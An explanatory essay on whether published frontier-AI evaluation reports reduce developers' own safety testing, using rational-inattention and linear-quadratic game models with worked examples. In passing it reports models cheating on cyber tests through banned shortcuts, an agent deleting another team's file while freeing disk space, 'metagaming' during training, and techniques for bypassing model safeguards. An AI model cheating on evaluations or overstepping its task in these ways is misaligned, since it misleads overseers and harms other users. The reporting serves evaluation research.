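# Does publishing frontier-model evaluation results reduce developers' own safety testing?

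## What is published about frontier models, and what do developers test themselves?

In a public evaluation report, a government body or independent evaluator describes how a named AI model did on a set of tests. The companies that build the models test them too, mostly out of public view. In economic theory, people who receive better information for free tend to gather less of their own. Developers might therefore test less when governments publish careful test results, and the public would then gain less from the reports than it seems to. Whether developers respond this way depends on what the reports contain and what the companies' own tests are for.

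### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its first year, uses a working rule that counts systems as frontier if they are likely to match or beat the current best on general abilities.

An evaluation is a test with a defined task and a way of scoring the result. Many evaluations only measure how useful a model is. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* uses the term "safety evaluation" only for tests of risk, whether from misuse or accident. The evaluations that take the least work are sets of questions, with a second AI model grading the answers against an expert's marking scheme. Others give the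 model tools and a long task, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer. Uplift studies, which take the most work, compare people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, internet search.

Red-teaming is a search, by people or AI systems, for ways to make a model cause harm or fail. It's more open-ended than a set of questions. Experts at the AI Security Institute either work through the steps of a chosen scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. A safeguard test measures how well a model's trained refusals and the filters around it withstand attempts to get past them. Testers who want to know the worst a model could do switch those protections off, so the same model can show alarming abilities in a capability test and still do well in a safeguard test.

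These methods differ a lot in how long they take. The institute's early plan had three tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work took one to two weeks. Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift study, could take several weeks, and the institute reserved it for models that had already produced worrying results.

A system card is the developer's own report on a release. Pre-deployment access means that a developer lets an outsider test a model before the public can use it. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, describes testing that took less than three weeks. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to its new flagship model on October 26, 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered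 its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio also tested a version with no biological safeguards. OpenAI has not released that version, so nobody could test it without the company's help.

### Who publishes results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the main government publisher of frontier-model evaluations at the end of 2026. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), released on December 1, describes attacks by three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time,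 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result shows what the model can do, but little about what a customer could get the public version to do.

AISI also publishes studies of model behaviour, including one in July 2026 on models cheating in its cyber tests by taking banned shortcuts. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1% across five models, with 475 runs per model.

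The American counterpart has a new name. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It sits within NIST, the US standards agency, and it stopped publishing its model reports in 2026. It still puts out guidance on method: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment on November 24. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

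NIST also runs a separate programme with a similar purpose, the AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley described that July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data that outsiders cannot see and publishes the scores on a public website. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tasks so far: reading measurements from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking variants in human genomes, and spotting public-safety events in images. None of them tests for a hazard, so the programme is mostly irrelevant to the question of safety testing. NIST also warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

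Two private trackers appeared in the first days of December. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched one of them, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that allow comparison between models) and 78 model reports. It covers nine risk areas, and the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has 16 results. An attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of getting through on one attempt, compared with 2.9% for biological weapons. The model cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs. The cheating test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

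Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming contests, which supply the attacks for its tests. In the contest that ended on November 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked.

The other tracker comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm best known for ranking models by ability and price. Its Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), covers 56 models and combines four existing public evaluations with a new one that uses common tricks for getting round refusals. A model that refused everything would top a ranking based only on refusals, so the index also counts how often models answer harmless requests on the same topics, though it gives refusals more weight. The firm left out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right answer there depends on judgment or context.

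Concordia AI also has a platform in China that, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, tracks models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, so it isn't the kind of public evaluation report discussed here, although its name resembles that of the Artificial Analysis index.

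### One report in detail

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) is a good example because it is short and describes its method. V4 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so anyone can download it. CAISI, the American centre, ran its own copy on rented chips. It chose nine benchmarks in five domains before it saw any results, and compared the model with three American ones.

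| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
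| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall rating uses a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The centre found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of scores, weighting each domain equally. On the published scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek's model by 460 points, which gives it about twelve times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

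The centre's most useful finding came from comparing its results with DeepSeek's. V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, but on the centre's suite it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The model did worst on tests missing from DeepSeek's report, two of which use non-public tasks. A faulty set-up could have produced the same gap, so the centre first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more.

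The May report leaves out much of what a safety report would cover. Only its hacking benchmark bears directly on misuse. The centre reported no tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, whether it helps with biological or chemical weapons, or how it behaves as an agent, such as whether it cheats or deceives its user. The centre's earlier report on DeepSeek models, which NIST announced in September 2025, did cover security. A company considering V4 Pro for a product could learn the model's cost per task from the May report, but not how easily an attacker could hijack it.

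### Testing inside the company

Internal testing is safety testing that a developer runs or pays for on its own models, whether or not it publishes the results. It starts during training, on unfinished versions of the model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming" in training, which roughly means reasoning about the test or the training process instead of the task.

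The next stage comes before the company's own staff start using the model, which is often well before the public does. That card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have a section on internal deployment. OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating its use on real internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent.

Testing before release has the most formal structure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a typical process in which the company's own teams check first whether the model has dangerous capabilities and then whether the protections are good enough. Outside testers can confirm or supplement either check. The capability check uses thresholds the company set beforehand, and under Frontier Model Forum guidance its result should inform what the company does next. In *Common Elements of Frontier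 AI Safety Policies* (2025), the non-profit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. For GPT-6.2, the process ended in a set of ratings. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models in the family were rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and only Astra was rated "High" for AI self-improvement.

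Developers still have reasons to test a model after release. They may update it or connect it to new tools, and outsiders may find new ways around its safeguards. Developers also have evidence that nobody else has. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test for false statements on cases that users had flagged.

Outsiders see the card published with a model's release, which contains the tests the company chose to report. They don't normally see results on abandoned versions, tests the company considered and dropped, full transcripts, or how many hours and dollars the work took. They may also never hear of a problem the company found and fixed in time. SecureBio described a rare public example of a problem being fixed. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this, and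 OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The public knows about the weakness because SecureBio wrote about it, and might never have learned of it if an OpenAI employee had found it instead.

Outside testers can't always choose what they publish, either. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes some arrangements in which evaluators may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text, and others in which the company writes its own summary of the findings.

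The same outside organisation can do both public and internal testing. Gray Swan publishes a tracker and also sells private testing to developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises the findings from this private testing as rigorous enough to cite in a system card. The paid work counts as internal testing because the developer decides how much of it to buy. If public reports led developers to cut back on testing, contracts like these might be among the first things they cut.

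### The question

The question is whether publishing evaluation reports causes developers to do less internal testing than they otherwise would. Internal testing could grow every year, as models become more capable and more dangerous, and still be less than it would have been without publication. Economists call it crowding-out when better public information causes people to gather less information privately, and crowding-in when it causes them to gather more.

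Publication is separate from external testing, since a government can test a model and tell only the developer, or tell nobody. The rules for testing can also be kept private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the US administration had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August and not released it. OpenAI changed its model after a private report from SecureBio in the autumn, and SecureBio published its findings only on December 2. Publication therefore can't have been the direct cause of any effect the private report had on OpenAI's own testing. Publication adds an audience of rivals, customers and regulators. It can also affect testing in advance, since a developer that expects a public report may change its testing plans before the report comes out.

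"Less internal testing" could mean several things, depending on the measure, and the measures can move in opposite directions. The simplest is the number of tests, and another is expert hours. If a developer drops two red-teaming exercises of 500 expert hours each and adds 300 automated tests that need 100 expert hours in total, it runs 298 more tests with 900 fewer expert hours. People who worry about cuts to testing would probably care more about the hours, but hours are a worse guide than they used to be because AI systems now do some red-teaming.

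A third measure is the developers' share of all testing. It is the easiest to misread because it can fall even when developers test as much as before. If developers spend a steady 9,000 hours a year on testing while outside testing grows from 1,000 hours a year to 3,000, their share drops from 90% to 75%.

Testing can also be measured by the information gained, meaning how much a developer's own tests reduce its uncertainty about its model. The economic theory is about this quantity, which counts of tests or hours don't capture. In the DeepSeek evaluation, all four models scored between 90% and 100% on all three mathematics benchmarks. A fourth benchmark of the same kind would have added to the count but given the centre very little information, whereas scores on PortBench alone ranged from 41% to 78%. A developer could therefore lose much more information by dropping one good test than by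 dropping dozens of redundant ones. No developer publishes a figure for information gained, and it isn't obvious that any of them could calculate one, so most of the available evidence is about tests and hours.

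## Why would a free public report lead one developer to test less?

A developer has less to gain from testing its model if it already has a good idea of how dangerous the model is, perhaps from a public report. Under some strong assumptions, economists can calculate exactly how much less testing it would do. The simplest case has one developer and no rivals.

### The developer's decision

Suppose a developer has to choose how strong to make a model's safeguards without knowing how hazardous the model is. Let θ (theta) be the hazard level and *a* the strength of the safeguards, measured on the same scale so that the best choice is *a* = θ. The developer's loss is the squared error, (*a* − θ)². Being off by 2 is then four times as bad as being off by 1, and safeguards that are too strict are as bad as safeguards that are too weak by the same amount.

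Anthropic made a decision like this in the summer of 2026. The US government had imposed export controls because of a technique for bypassing the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier (a filter) that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) notes that the filter may also block harmless requests. Anthropic could therefore lose by blocking too little or too much, though the two losses were probably not equal.

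A developer that can't test should set *a* at its average estimate of θ. Its expected loss is then the variance of its belief. For example, if it thinks θ is equally likely to be 4 or 6, it should choose 5. It will be off by 1 either way, so its loss is 1. A perfect test would reduce the loss to 0, so the test is worth 1 to the developer. Real tests are imperfect, so the developer needs a way to measure how much it learns from them.

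### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty and comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If one answer has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a test reduces entropy:

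I(θ; s) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | s)]

Here H is entropy, s is the test result and E means the average over possible results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model can plan a certain attack, and that a test will leave it 90% sure one way or the other. The test provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. This measure is an average, and a single surprising result can leave a developer less certain than before.

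The hazard level is a number, and economists usually assume that beliefs about a number like this follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). A normal distribution with variance σ² has entropy ½ log(2πeσ²). If a test reduces the variance from σ² to *v*, the constants cancel and the information gained is

I = ½ log(σ²/*v*).

One bit therefore cuts the variance to a quarter and halves the standard deviation. Cover and Thomas (1991) point out in *Rate Distortion Theory* that each further bit divides the expected squared error by four. Certainty would take an infinite number of bits, so a developer that pays for each bit never reaches it. The algebra is simpler with natural logarithms, which give the information in nats. A bit is about 0.69 nats.

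### Rational inattention

Rational inattention is the theory that people choose how much to learn by weighing the value of information against the attention it takes. In *Rational Inattention* (2006), the economist Christopher Sims explains why he proposed the theory in two earlier papers, from 1998 and 2003. People and firms respond slowly to economic news even when the news is free, and economists had explained this with various assumptions, such as the cost of changing prices. Sims thought these explanations became too elaborate when economists tried to fit them to the data. He suggested instead that people can process only a limited amount of information at a time, much as an internet connection can carry only so many bits per second, and that they use this capacity where it is most useful to them.

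Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review the work that followed. They write that the theory differs from older accounts of costly information because people can choose any kind of signal they like. A manager setting a price, for example, could learn a little about everything or a lot about periods of low demand. In the usual version, a signal's cost is its mutual information with the unknown multiplied by a constant, λ (lambda). This formula makes most sense if learning is like asking well-chosen yes-or-no questions that each take the same effort, because the mutual information is then proportional to the number of questions.

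A company that pays for red-teaming isn't inattentive in the ordinary sense, so the theory applies to it only if testing costs behave like the costs of attention, with half a bit of information available for half the price of a full bit.

### How much testing is worth buying

Ui (2022), in *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, adds a free public signal to this theory. Ui has in mind policymakers such as central banks, but the algebra is the same for a government institute that publishes test results. The developer first reads the public report, which leaves it with a normally distributed belief about θ with variance σ². The precision of this belief, τ (tau), is 1/σ², and Ui calls it the precision of public information. The developer then decides how much to test, at a price of λ per nat, before setting its safeguards.

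The developer could buy many kinds of test, so the first step is to find the cheapest one that reduces the expected squared error to some level *v*. Cover and Thomas prove that any such test must provide at least ½ ln(σ²/*v*) nats. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so the entropy of the error that remains after the test can't be higher than that of a normal distribution with variance *v*. Subtracting this upper limit from the entropy before the test gives the minimum information the test must provide. A test whose result is a number with normally distributed noise provides exactly this much, so the developer can do no better.

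Other tests can provide as much information but reduce the variance less. A test that shows only whether θ is above or below the developer's estimate provides one bit but leaves 36% of the variance, compared with 25% for the noisy number.

That leaves the developer with only *v* to choose. It wants to minimise

*v* + (λ/2) ln(σ²/*v*),

where *v* can't be larger than σ². The first term is the expected loss from badly set safeguards, and the second is the cost of testing. Reducing *v* by a small amount saves that same amount in expected loss, and costs λ/(2*v*) times as much in testing. While *v* is large, the saving is greater than the cost. The two are equal when *v* = λ/2, and any testing beyond that point costs more than it saves.

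If the variance is still above λ/2 after the public report, the developer tests until it falls to λ/2. Otherwise, the developer doesn't test. Ui states this as a lemma and credits it to a later edition of Cover and Thomas's textbook.

The stopping point, λ/2, doesn't depend on σ². A developer that starts with a better public report therefore ends up exactly as uncertain as it would have been with a worse one, and buys less testing on the way. To see how much less, let τ₀ be the precision of its belief before it reads the report. The two kinds of information are

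- public: ½ ln(τ/τ₀)
- private: ½ ln(2/(λτ)), or zero if τ is above 2/λ.

By the chain rule, information from successive sources adds up. As long as the developer is still testing, the total is ½ ln(2/(λτ₀)), which does not depend on τ. Each extra bit of public information therefore reduces private information by exactly one bit. Ui describes public and private signals in this case as perfect substitutes.

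Ui's version also has a parameter β, which is how far the best action moves when θ rises by one unit. The developer then stops testing when the variance of its belief about θ is λ/(2β²), and it does no testing once public precision reaches

τ = 2β²/λ.

### A worked example

With β = 1 and λ = 0.25 per nat, the developer tests until the variance is 0.125, which is a precision of 8. It doesn't test at all if public information already provides that precision. Suppose that without a report, its precision before testing is 2.

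| Public precision (τ) | Variance before testing | Public information (bits) | Private information (bits) | Variance after testing | Cost of testing | Expected loss plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no report) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.298 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.212 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

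With no report, the developer does one bit of testing, which costs 0.173 and reduces its expected loss by 0.375. A second bit would cost the same but reduce the loss by only another 0.094, so the developer stops at one. A report that doubles the precision to 4 provides half a bit, so the developer cuts its own testing to half a bit and still has one bit in total. A report that raises the precision to 8 provides the whole bit, and the developer does no testing.

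With a public report of precision 8, the safeguards are no better than they were with no report. Their expected squared error is 0.125 in both cases. The developer is better off only because it no longer spends 0.173 on testing. Greater precision improves the safeguards only above 8, where there is no private testing left to displace.

Raising the stakes doesn't change the rate at which public information replaces private testing, but that information must be more precise before the developer stops testing. If β is 2, the loss from an error about θ is four times as large, and the developer keeps testing until public precision reaches 32. It gathers two bits privately with no report and one bit when a report brings public precision to 8, so the report still displaces one bit, but half of the private testing remains. If these assumptions held, a developer would be more likely to go on testing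 for catastrophic hazards than for minor ones after a good public report.

Cheaper testing can obscure the report's effect. Suppose AI systems take over some of the red-teaming and halve λ to 0.125, just as a report raises public precision from 2 to 4. The developer still buys one bit, so an outsider who could measure the information it buys would see no change, although it would have bought 1.5 bits without the report. An outsider who looked at spending would see it fall by half, from 0.173 to 0.087, and might attribute the whole fall to the report, although cheaper testing alone would have reduced spending to 0.130.

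### Several hazards, or a fixed testing team

A developer worries about more than one hazard. If the hazards are independent and testing has a constant price, the developer can decide how much to test for each one separately. A public report on cyberattacks would then lead it to do less cyber testing without changing its biological testing.

The result is different if the developer has a fixed amount of testing capacity, such as a team that is always busy. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that Sims's 2003 paper used a fixed limit like this, and the price λ came into use partly for simplicity. With a fixed limit and one hazard, a public report doesn't reduce the developer's own testing. At a public precision of 4, the team in the example would still provide its one bit, reducing the variance to 0.0625.

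When there are two hazards, a report on one can lead the team to shift some testing to the other. Cover and Thomas show that the best way to divide a fixed number of bits is to leave the same variance on every hazard that receives any. Suppose cyber and biological hazards each start with a variance of 0.5 and the team can provide two bits, so it puts one toward each. If a report then halves the cyber variance to 0.25, the team puts 0.75 bits toward cyber and 1.25 toward biology. Its total testing is the same, but someone who tracked only cyber testing would call this crowding-out. How far publication reduces testing therefore depends heavily on whether companies set their testing budgets according to what they still need to know, or set them in advance and let the testers decide where to look.

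### Assumptions

The one-for-one result needs all of the following, and some of them look doubtful for frontier models.

- The public report costs the developer nothing to read and use. If its staff have to check the methods or repeat the tests before they can rely on the results, the report is partly a new source of work.
- It arrives before the developer decides how much to test and how strong to make its safeguards. SecureBio's published findings on GPT-6.2 Astra came too late for that decision, though perhaps not for the next model.
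- It concerns the same unknown as the developer's own tests. The AI Security Institute's cyber tests of the same model, run with its cyber safeguards off, would leave OpenAI just as unsure as before about how well those safeguards work.
- Beliefs are normal and the loss is the squared error. Together these imply that only the precision of a report matters and its content doesn't. An alarming report would reduce testing exactly as much as a reassuring one. This seems wrong as a description of how people test, since the AI Security Institute's own plan kept full red-teaming for models with worrying results. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who reads more carefully when the balance is negative, because mistakes there lead to fees. A developer whose mistakes cost more at high hazard levels would likewise want to look harder after bad news.
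- The cost of testing is proportional to the reduction in entropy, and the developer can buy as little or as much as it likes. Sims himself doubted that bits are a good measure of the cost of investigations such as clinical trials, which have more in common with red-teaming than reading the news does.
- The developer bears the whole loss from getting its safeguards wrong, and tests for no other reason. If it bore only a quarter of the loss in the worked example, it would stop testing at a variance of 0.5. That is where it starts, so it would do no testing even without a public report, and there would be nothing to crowd out.
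- What other developers do makes no difference to its best choice. In Ui's notation this is α = 0, and the exchange is exactly one for one only in this case.

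## How does rivalry between developers change the effect?

A developer that sees a rival weaken its safeguards may decide that it can weaken its own, or it may see a chance to win customers as the safer choice. Either way, its best choice of safeguards depends on what its rivals do as well as on the hazard. Ui shows that one bit of public information, which would otherwise replace exactly one bit of private testing, then replaces more than one bit if developers want to match their rivals' safeguards and less than one if they want to differ from them.

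### The game

Let A be the average strength of the other developers' safeguards. The developer's best choice is now

αA + βθ

instead of βθ, and its loss is the squared distance between its safeguards and this target. Economists call this a linear-quadratic game, because the payoffs are quadratic and the best choice is a linear function of the unknown θ and the others' average action. The number α (alpha) is the slope of the best response. With α = 0.5, a developer strengthens its safeguards by half a unit when the others' average rises by one unit.

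Safeguards are strategic complements if α is above zero, meaning that a developer adds safeguards when others do, and strategic substitutes if α is below zero, meaning that it cuts them. Investment can be a complement because some projects are more profitable when other firms invest too. Output is often a substitute because a firm usually wants to produce less when its competitors produce more. Ui assumes that α is below 1. Otherwise each developer would respond to an increase by the others with an increase at least as large, and safeguards would never settle.

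All the developers read the same public report, test privately, and then choose their safeguards without seeing the others' choices, so each has to predict A. A developer's own tests for θ also help it predict A, because its rivals are testing for θ too and will respond to what they find.

The information fraction γ (gamma) is the share of the variance in a developer's target that its own tests explain. A developer that does no testing has γ = 0. A developer's private information is −½ log(1 − γ), so if γ is 0.75, a quarter of the variance remains and the developer has gained one bit. Ui's text describes γ as the square root of the correlation between the developer's action and its target, but the formulas only work if γ is the square of that correlation.

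To find out how much developers test, suppose the hazard is one unit higher than the public report suggests. Other developers detect part of the difference and strengthen their safeguards by *m* units on average, so each developer's target rises by β + α*m*. Its own tests explain a share γ of the variation in the target, so it strengthens its safeguards by γ(β + α*m*) on average. The developers are identical in this game, so this must equal *m*. Solving gives *m* = βγ/(1 − αγ), so the target rises by β/(1 − αγ).

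The variance of θ after the public report is 1/τ, so the variance of the target is β²/((1 − αγ)²τ). The developer follows the same rule as it would without rivals, and tests until the variance of its target is λ/2. Testing leaves a share 1 − γ of the variance, so this share of the target's variance must equal λ/2. Rearranging gives Ui's equilibrium condition:

τ = (2β²/λ) · (1 − γ)/(1 − αγ)².

Rivals matter only through the term (1 − αγ)², which acts like a change in the stakes. With β = 1 and no rivals, the developer's target rises by one unit for each unit of hazard. With α = 0.5 and rivals whose γ is 0.93, the target rises by 1.87 units, so more testing is worthwhile.

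By Ui's Proposition 1, this condition has exactly one solution, and so there is one equilibrium, if α is 1/2 or less. Developers then stop testing at the same public precision as a single developer would, 2β²/λ. If α is above 1/2, there can be several equilibria for a given public precision.

### Total information

Adding the public and private information together gives a total of

½ log(2β² / (λτ₀(1 − αγ)²)),

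where τ₀ is again the precision of a developer's belief before it reads the report. The precision of the report, τ, affects this total only through γ. A better report lowers γ because developers test less. If α is zero, that makes no difference to the total. If α is positive, a lower γ makes 1 − αγ larger and the total smaller, so developers end up knowing less than they did with a worse report. If α is negative, the total rises. This is Ui's Proposition 2.

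The table adds rivals to the single-developer example, which had β = 1, λ = 0.25 and a precision of 2 without a report. All amounts are in bits.

| α | Private, no report (τ = 2) | Private, τ = 4 | Total, no report | Total, τ = 4 | Total, τ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (substitutes) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.90 | 1.27 | 1.90 | 1.77 | 1 |

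When α is 0.5, developers respond to the half-bit report (τ = 4) by cutting 0.63 bits of their own testing, so their total information falls by 0.13 bits. The variance of their belief about the hazard rises from 0.036 to 0.043. A second half-bit, which raises the precision to 8, eliminates the remaining 1.27 bits of testing and leaves a variance of 0.125, about three and a half times the variance with no report. When α is −0.5, developers cut only 0.35 bits of testing in response to the first half-bit, so their total information rises by 0.15 bits.

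Ui attributes the result under complements to the extra value that developers who want to match each other put on information they all share. A public report helps a developer predict its rivals because they have read it too. The formula also gives a second explanation. When rivals test less, they respond less to whatever the report missed, so a developer that wants to match them has less reason to look for it. Under substitutes, rivals who respond to a hidden hazard reduce the developer's own need to respond. If they test less, the developer has to do more of the responding itself, so it cuts its own testing less.

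The number of private bits that one more public bit displaces is the marginal rate of substitution:

(1 − αγ)/(1 − α(2 − γ)).

This is 1 when α is zero. With α = 0.5, it is 1.15 at a public precision of 2 and 1.41 at a precision of 4, and it grows without limit as the precision approaches 8. With α = −0.5, it is 0.76 at a precision of 2 and falls towards 0.5. It stays above zero for every negative α, so developers' wish to act differently from each other weakens crowding-out but can't reverse it.

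A larger α raises the rate if γ stays the same, but developers with a larger α also test more, so the rate can fall. At a public precision of 2, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 increases private information from 1.90 to 2.93 bits and slightly lowers the rate, from 1.15 to 1.11. Crowding-out is most severe when developers follow each other closely and the public report is good enough that they do little testing of their own.

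### Earlier models

Economists studied this question with central banks in mind. In a companion paper, *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, Ui (2022) traces the debate over central bank transparency to a 2002 article by Morris and Shin. They showed that people who want to match each other can rely too heavily on a public signal, so a better signal can leave them worse off. In their model, people can't choose how much private information they have.

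In 2009 Hellwig and Veldkamp modelled a linear-quadratic game in which people choose what information to acquire. People who want to do what others do also want to know what others know, so one person's learning encourages another's. In 2014 Colombo, Femminis and Pavan found that better public information always reduces the precision of the private information such people acquire, and reduces it more when α is larger. Ui's version lets people choose any kind of signal, which makes this crowding-out even more sensitive to α.

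In most of this work, crowding-out is the normal outcome in linear-quadratic games. The exceptions require either a large α or a different kind of decision.

### When a better report leads to more testing

Ui's exception applies only when α is above 1/2. With α = 0.75 and the other numbers unchanged, there are three equilibria when public precision is between 8 and 10.67. Private information in each equilibrium is as follows.

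| Public precision | No testing | Low testing | High testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.19 bits (γ = 0.23) | 1.40 bits (γ = 0.86) |
| 10 | 0 | 0.42 bits (γ = 0.44) | 1.16 bits (γ = 0.80) |

In the low-testing equilibrium, a better report goes with more private testing (crowding-in). At a precision of 9, a developer's variance is already below λ/2, so it has no reason to test unless its rivals test enough for their responses to matter. At a precision of 10, the developer is less uncertain to begin with, so its rivals have to respond more strongly before testing is worthwhile, and the level of testing in this equilibrium is therefore higher.

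Developers probably wouldn't stay in this equilibrium, because it is unstable. If, at a precision of 9, a developer's rivals respond to each unit of hazard by 0.03 units more than the equilibrium requires, its best reply is to respond by about 0.04 units more, so testing drifts up towards the high level. If the rivals respond slightly less than required, testing drifts down to zero. The two outer equilibria are stable, and neither has any crowding-in.

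In the high-testing equilibrium, private information falls gradually to 0.79 bits as public precision rises to 10.67. Just above 10.67, this equilibrium no longer exists, and private testing drops straight to zero. Developers that follow each other very closely could therefore keep testing through several improvements in public reports and then all stop after a small one.

Crowding-in happens more easily when the decision is yes or no. Szkup and Trevino, in *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, study investors who must decide whether to join a project that succeeds only if enough of them do. The state of the economy determines how many are enough. An investor can err by joining a project that fails or by staying out of one that succeeds. When these mistakes cost the same, better public information leads investors to gather more information of their own if it suggests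 the outcome is close, and less if it suggests the outcome is clear.

A developer faces a similar decision when it judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the developer's belief about θ is centred on the threshold with a precision of 1. If its own test has a precision of 16, it will be wrong 7.8% of the time. Doubling the test's precision would reduce this to 5.6%, a drop of 2.2 percentage points. Now suppose a public report raises the precision of the belief to 4 and leaves it centred on the threshold. The developer will be wrong more often, because the model is now likely to be near the threshold, but the same improvement in its test reduces mistakes from 14.8% to 10.8%, a drop of 3.9 points. The report has therefore made better testing more valuable. A report that moved the belief far from the threshold would have made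 it less valuable.

These figures are for one developer, so they leave out the investors' need to coordinate. Szkup and Trevino find that this need weakens crowding-in, but doesn't eliminate it, when the two mistakes cause equal losses. In their game, unlike in Hellwig and Veldkamp's model, complements in actions don't always lead to complements in learning.

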